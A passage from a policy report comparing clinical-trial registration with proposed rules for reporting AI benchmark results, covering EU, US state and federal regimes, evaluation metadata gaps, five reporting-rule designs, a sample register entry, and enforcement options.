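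The FDA now at least sends warnings over missing trial data. The most recent went to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Under the FDA's 2018 draft guidance, such notices come before any fine.

Even an unenforced law may increase reporting. In October 2020, about 90% of the overdue trials from thirty UK universities had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the US law was thought to cover only four of those trials. Among trials with a legal duty to report, 36% had no results. This comparison exaggerates the law's effect, though, because universities post fewer results than companies do and the UK universities may have used other registries.

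### What worked without enforcement

Disclosing the number of trials has worked best, and it worked without fines. Journals can enforce registration by refusing papers on unregistered trials, because researchers want to be published. Even so, the Californian researchers had registered only 64% of their trials in advance, and Turner and colleagues note that many journals still accept unregistered trials.

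Registering outcomes in advance has only partly worked. The registry entry preserves the original plan, but the journals that could have enforced it often didn't check papers against it, and they didn't publish most of COMPare's correction letters.

Getting sponsors to report results has depended most on enforcement. By the time results are due, a sponsor may want nothing more from the registry, so the only pressure left is a fine, which the regulator must choose to impose. Companies submit complete results when they need the FDA's approval for a drug. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) reports that companies also completed the follow-up studies the FDA requested at approval for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned, and made most of the results public.

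## Reporting rules for AI evaluations

Medical journals can enforce trial registration because researchers want to publish in them. AI developers announce results on their own websites, where no editor can reject them, so a rule for reporting benchmarks needs another means of enforcement. Governments have started to provide one, but mostly for safety tests. None of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires developers to publish all their capability results.

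### What developers must disclose now

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as serious cyberattacks or loss of human control. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other appropriate methods.

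Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories send the AI Office, the EU's regulator, a report on each general-purpose AI model with systemic risk by the time they put the model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. Signatories also explain how they ran and scored each test, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. A signatory that reported only its best-of-five scores would probably not meet these requirements.

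The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories publish a summary for the public only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. If a developer withheld a hacking score from its announcement, the AI Office should still see it, but an index maker would not. A withheld score in competition mathematics might reach neither, because the developer could reasonably consider it irrelevant to systemic risk.

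The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict market access, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

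California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives the public a little more information. When the largest developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They don't have to publish ordinary capability scores, and their summaries can leave out individual results. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

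At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

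In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not promised to publish any test results.

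| Rule | Test results it covers | Who sees them | Could an index maker see that a capability score is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | All results relevant to systemic risk | AI Office in full, public in summary | No |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Public, in summary | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California's | Public, in summary | No |
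| White House accord | None specified | Auditor and board committee | No |

These rules do little for capability indices, which isn't a failing because they aim to reduce risk. The rules and the indices overlap most on tests of dangerous skills. The Epoch index relies on developers' reports for 14 benchmarks. Of these, the hacking test Cybench is the clearest example of one whose results the AI Office should receive.

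### Records without settings

Even when developers publish a score, they rarely publish enough for anyone to repeat the test. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 records, each covering one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring it. They found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one of a minimal set of settings. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on answer length from 95.6%. For tests in which a model works as an agent, every record lacked the plan for the evaluation and the limits on it.

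In the pairs that both had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of that gap might come from how the data reached the collection. Evaluation software logs its settings automatically, whereas a developer may describe them in a PDF that nobody has converted. Still, an index maker who wants to compare thousands of scores needs machine-readable settings.

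The data come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository for evaluation results that launched in February 2026. It has converters for several popular testing programs, and each record shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the test. It can also hold results for individual questions, which would help people repeat a test and are needed to correct for lucky winners and hidden variants, as described earlier.

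Evaluation Cards show what each record contains and lacks. They assign no grades or penalties, and developers don't have to fill in every field. Reuel and colleagues chose this design because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand.

Neither Evaluation Cards nor Every Eval Ever can reveal a withheld score, because a test that nobody reported has no record. Evaluation Cards have a field for linking to a plan registered before the test, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. If Every Eval Ever also accepted records marked "planned" or "omitted", it could serve as a register.

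### Five designs for a reporting rule

Reporting rules could deal with empty cells in at least five ways, and each solves a different part of the missing-data problem.

| Design | What it does about missing scores | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core tests for every release | Fills the same cells for every model | Training for the core tests, choice of variants |
| Public register of planned tests | Shows which results should exist | Tests a developer avoids because it expects a bad result |
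| Duty to publish or explain | Separates innocent gaps from suspicious ones | False or vague explanations |
| Confidential filing with an auditor | Lets one trusted party see withheld scores | Index makers still can't use them |
| Independent runs of empty cells | Fills a random sample of gaps | Models and tests that outsiders can't use |

**Fixed core tests** remove the developer's choice of benchmarks, so an index that used only the core results would have no bias from omitted ones. It would have fewer scores, but this matters less than one might expect. Suppose deviations have a standard deviation of 5 ability points, and developers otherwise publish half their results with a correlation of 0.5 between result and publication. Twenty scores that the developer selected then have a typical error of

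√(2.0² + 4.6²/20) = 2.2 points

where 2.0 is the bias and 4.6 is the spread of the published scores. Five core scores have no bias and a typical error of 5/√5, which is also 2.2 points. Five compulsory results would therefore measure ability about as well as twenty chosen ones.

**A public register** tells readers which scores exist, though it doesn't supply the missing ones. If a developer didn't publish a score listed there, readers could safely assume the worst. Without a register, that assumption is unjustified for most missing scores, as shown earlier. But a developer that can privately predict its results well can avoid registering the tests it expects to fail.

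**A duty to publish or explain** closes some of that gap because the developer must account for every benchmark on a list set by the rule. The explanations would also make sensitivity analysis more informative. In the earlier example of a one-point lead with five published and five missing results, the tipping point was 2 points. If four of the missing results are for image tests and the model can't process images, the tipping point rises to 6 points.

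**Confidential filing** suits results that a developer has good reason to keep private. Filing alone protects only the regulator or auditor from being misled, but an auditor could also publish how far the withheld results fall below the index's predictions on average, without revealing any single score. If five published results imply an ability of 150 and the auditor reports that five withheld results average 4 points lower, an index that weights all ten equally can lower its estimate to 148. The auditor would have to leave out the average when it covers only one or two results, because readers could work out the scores.

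Of the five designs, only **independent runs** need no cooperation from the developer, at least for public models and tests. They also provide the evidence for judging the other four. If a random sample of about 100 empty cells showed no shortfall, a heavier reporting rule would be hard to justify on grounds of bias.

The designs work better together. The most useful pair is probably a rule that developers must publish their results on a short core list of benchmarks or explain why they haven't, and random independent runs to check the explanations.

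### A sample register entry

The table shows two possible entries for an imaginary model. The company publishes the model's coding result but keeps its hacking result confidential.

| Field | Coding test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Date registered | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Model version | Model A, fixed on 26 February 2027 | Same |
| Benchmark version | Version 2.1, all 500 tasks | Version 1.3, all 40 tasks |
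| Settings | One attempt per task, high effort, temperature 1.0, 64,000-token limit, named software version | Same, but with ten attempts per task |
| Main measure | Share of all 500 tasks solved, counting crashes as failures | Share of all 40 tasks solved in at least one attempt |
| Variants tried | 6 | 6 |
| Earlier runs | 50-task trial on a previous checkpoint, 46% | None |
| Deadline | Day of release | Day of release |
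| Result | 62% | Filed with the auditor |
| Reason for omission | None | Hazardous capability, confirmed by the auditor |

The company fills in everything above the "Result" row before the main run, so it cannot drop crashed tasks or switch from one attempt to ten after seeing the score. Knowing the number of variants lets readers allow for luck. If the six variants were equally good, and scores varied by two percentage points between runs, the best of them would score about 2.5 points above its true level. The table includes a row for earlier runs because a 50-task trial already reveals a good deal about the final result.

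The literature supports some of these fields. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for developers to set the number of attempts in advance and for evaluators to follow fixed versions of models over time.

Researchers can already register such plans. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the Open Science Framework, a public site for recording research plans. Its plan covered how to handle missing values in an outcome based on the Epoch index. According to the paper, the registration came before the manuscript went online. Requiring only registration before publication would be too weak a standard for a benchmark register, because a developer could see its scores, write a plan to match and still register before the announcement.

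### When the duty should begin

A clinical trial starts when the first patient enrols, but AI evaluation has no such natural starting point because developers test models throughout training, often automatically. If a company saves 100 checkpoints and runs 30 benchmarks on each, a duty to report every run would produce 3,000 results for one model, nearly all for versions that no customer will use. But if the duty begins only at release, the company can see those results before choosing which tests to register.

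The best rule would start the reporting duty when the company fixes the version it intends to release, and would not let the company choose the tests. The company would run the listed tests on that version and declare how many earlier variants it had tried, but would not have to report each checkpoint's score. Some of the tests could use questions released only after the version is fixed, so that no earlier run could have included them.

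European regulators already use a trigger of this kind. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, which covers systemic risk, requires companies to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market (Future of Life Institute online edition). During development, they carry out lighter evaluations at points they define themselves, for instance by training compute or elapsed time. They must also update the report when a model's capabilities change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A public register could use the same triggers.

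A reporting rule that applies only when a model is released misses models that a company uses only internally. This gap hardly matters for a public index, since such models usually have no public scores. It matters more to someone who uses a trend line to judge how fast AI research is speeding up, because the strongest models may be missing from it.

### Why outsiders can't fill every gap

One might object that AI evaluations don't need reporting rules. Medicine depends on sponsors to report drug trials because trials are expensive to repeat, but anyone with an account and some money can run a public benchmark on a public model. On this view, funding independent evaluators would achieve more than regulating developers, and it would correct false scores as well as fill in missing ones.

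This is right for well-known models and cheap tests, but less convincing for the tests that now matter most. Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by the developer were most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agentic tests tend to be long and expensive, and their results depend heavily on the software around the model. An outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the outsider's setup was worse.

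This suggests a lighter rule for public benchmarks, under which developers would have to disclose their settings and give evaluators access, but not run every test themselves. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al.) likewise calls for shared infrastructure that brings outsiders' results together and policies that promote disclosure by developers.

### Training for the required tests

If the list of core benchmarks is fixed, developers know exactly what to train for. If one developer raised its core scores by two ability points this way, that would cancel the benefit of removing a two-point bias from selective publication. The new bias could also be harder to remove, since independent reruns don't correct for it.

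Drawing the tests at random would reduce the gain from training specifically for them. Suppose special training can add six points on eight known tests, and the gain shrinks in proportion as the developer spreads its effort over more tests. If the regulator draws eight tests from a pool of 40 after the model is final, the expected gain falls to 1.2 points. A developer that trains for 40 varied tests may also improve the model in ways that customers value. Private questions offer more protection, but someone must keep them secret, and the developer has to trust whoever runs the tests.

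The list would also need regular renewal. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% even among benchmarks less than two years old. Replacing the whole list at once would break comparisons over time, but an index that fits all scores jointly can remain comparable if benchmarks are replaced gradually, as long as enough models are tested on both old and new ones.

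### Results that are hazardous to publish

Criminals could use scores on weapons or hacking tests to choose a model. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some results, although they could also give this reason to hide embarrassing ones.

If the level of a dangerous capability is itself sensitive, the rule has to keep all results on that benchmark confidential, whether high or low. If developers withheld only high scores, say those above 60%, readers could infer from a missing score that the model scored above 60%, which is roughly what an attacker wants to know. When all results are confidential, an index maker should leave the benchmark out for every model. This makes the index narrower, but it avoids including only the scores developers were happy to publish.

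Developers can publish a score and withhold the questions and methods when only those details are sensitive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in model reports, and its sources include the CONSORT guideline for clinical trials.

The US government has chosen to keep the most sensitive tests secret. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a presidential order directs agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that only the federal government can combine classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing. This is a good argument for having the government hold the results.

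The argument for keeping scores confidential is weaker when applied to the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about a testing framework they couldn't read. A government can keep scores confidential while publishing which kinds of test it requires, who must take them and how many results each company has filed. Outsiders could then at least check that no company had skipped a required test.

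### Who could make developers comply

Proposals for registering AI evaluations come mainly from researchers. Reuel and colleagues registered the plan for their own literature review and cite PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. OpenAI's blueprint includes comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, which go some way towards registration but are not a public list of planned tests.

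Most of the opposition is to mandatory rules in general. Mascellino reports that President Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

Other critics accept the aim but doubt that the current plans will work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. Scope matters most for selective disclosure, because an auditor who examines only safety controls may never see the capability results that a company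 left out of its announcement.

Cost is also a fair concern. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, and the EU code lets smaller companies file less detailed reports. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the Act's training-compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They also urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Without enough people to read them, complete reports would do little more good than the trial registry entries that journals failed to check.

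Index makers could help enforce registration by refusing new developer-reported scores that have no register entry, much as journals refuse unregistered trials. The Epoch index would lose few scores, since most of its developer-reported benchmarks are old ones that developers have largely stopped using. For the same reason, the rule would put little pressure on developers. It would put more pressure on them if adopted by a leaderboard that accepts voluntary submissions, since a company that wants its model listed would have to register first.

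Government purchasing could provide more leverage. OpenAI's blueprint includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably make federal contracts depend on meeting the blueprint's requirements. An AI company that wanted a contract would then have much the same reason to file all of its test results as a drug company seeking FDA approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that the gate, the audits and the comparable reports depend on prerequisites that the blueprint leaves unstated. A purchasing rule for benchmark results would have the same problem, because officials can't reject a filing as incomplete until someone has decided which tests it must include.
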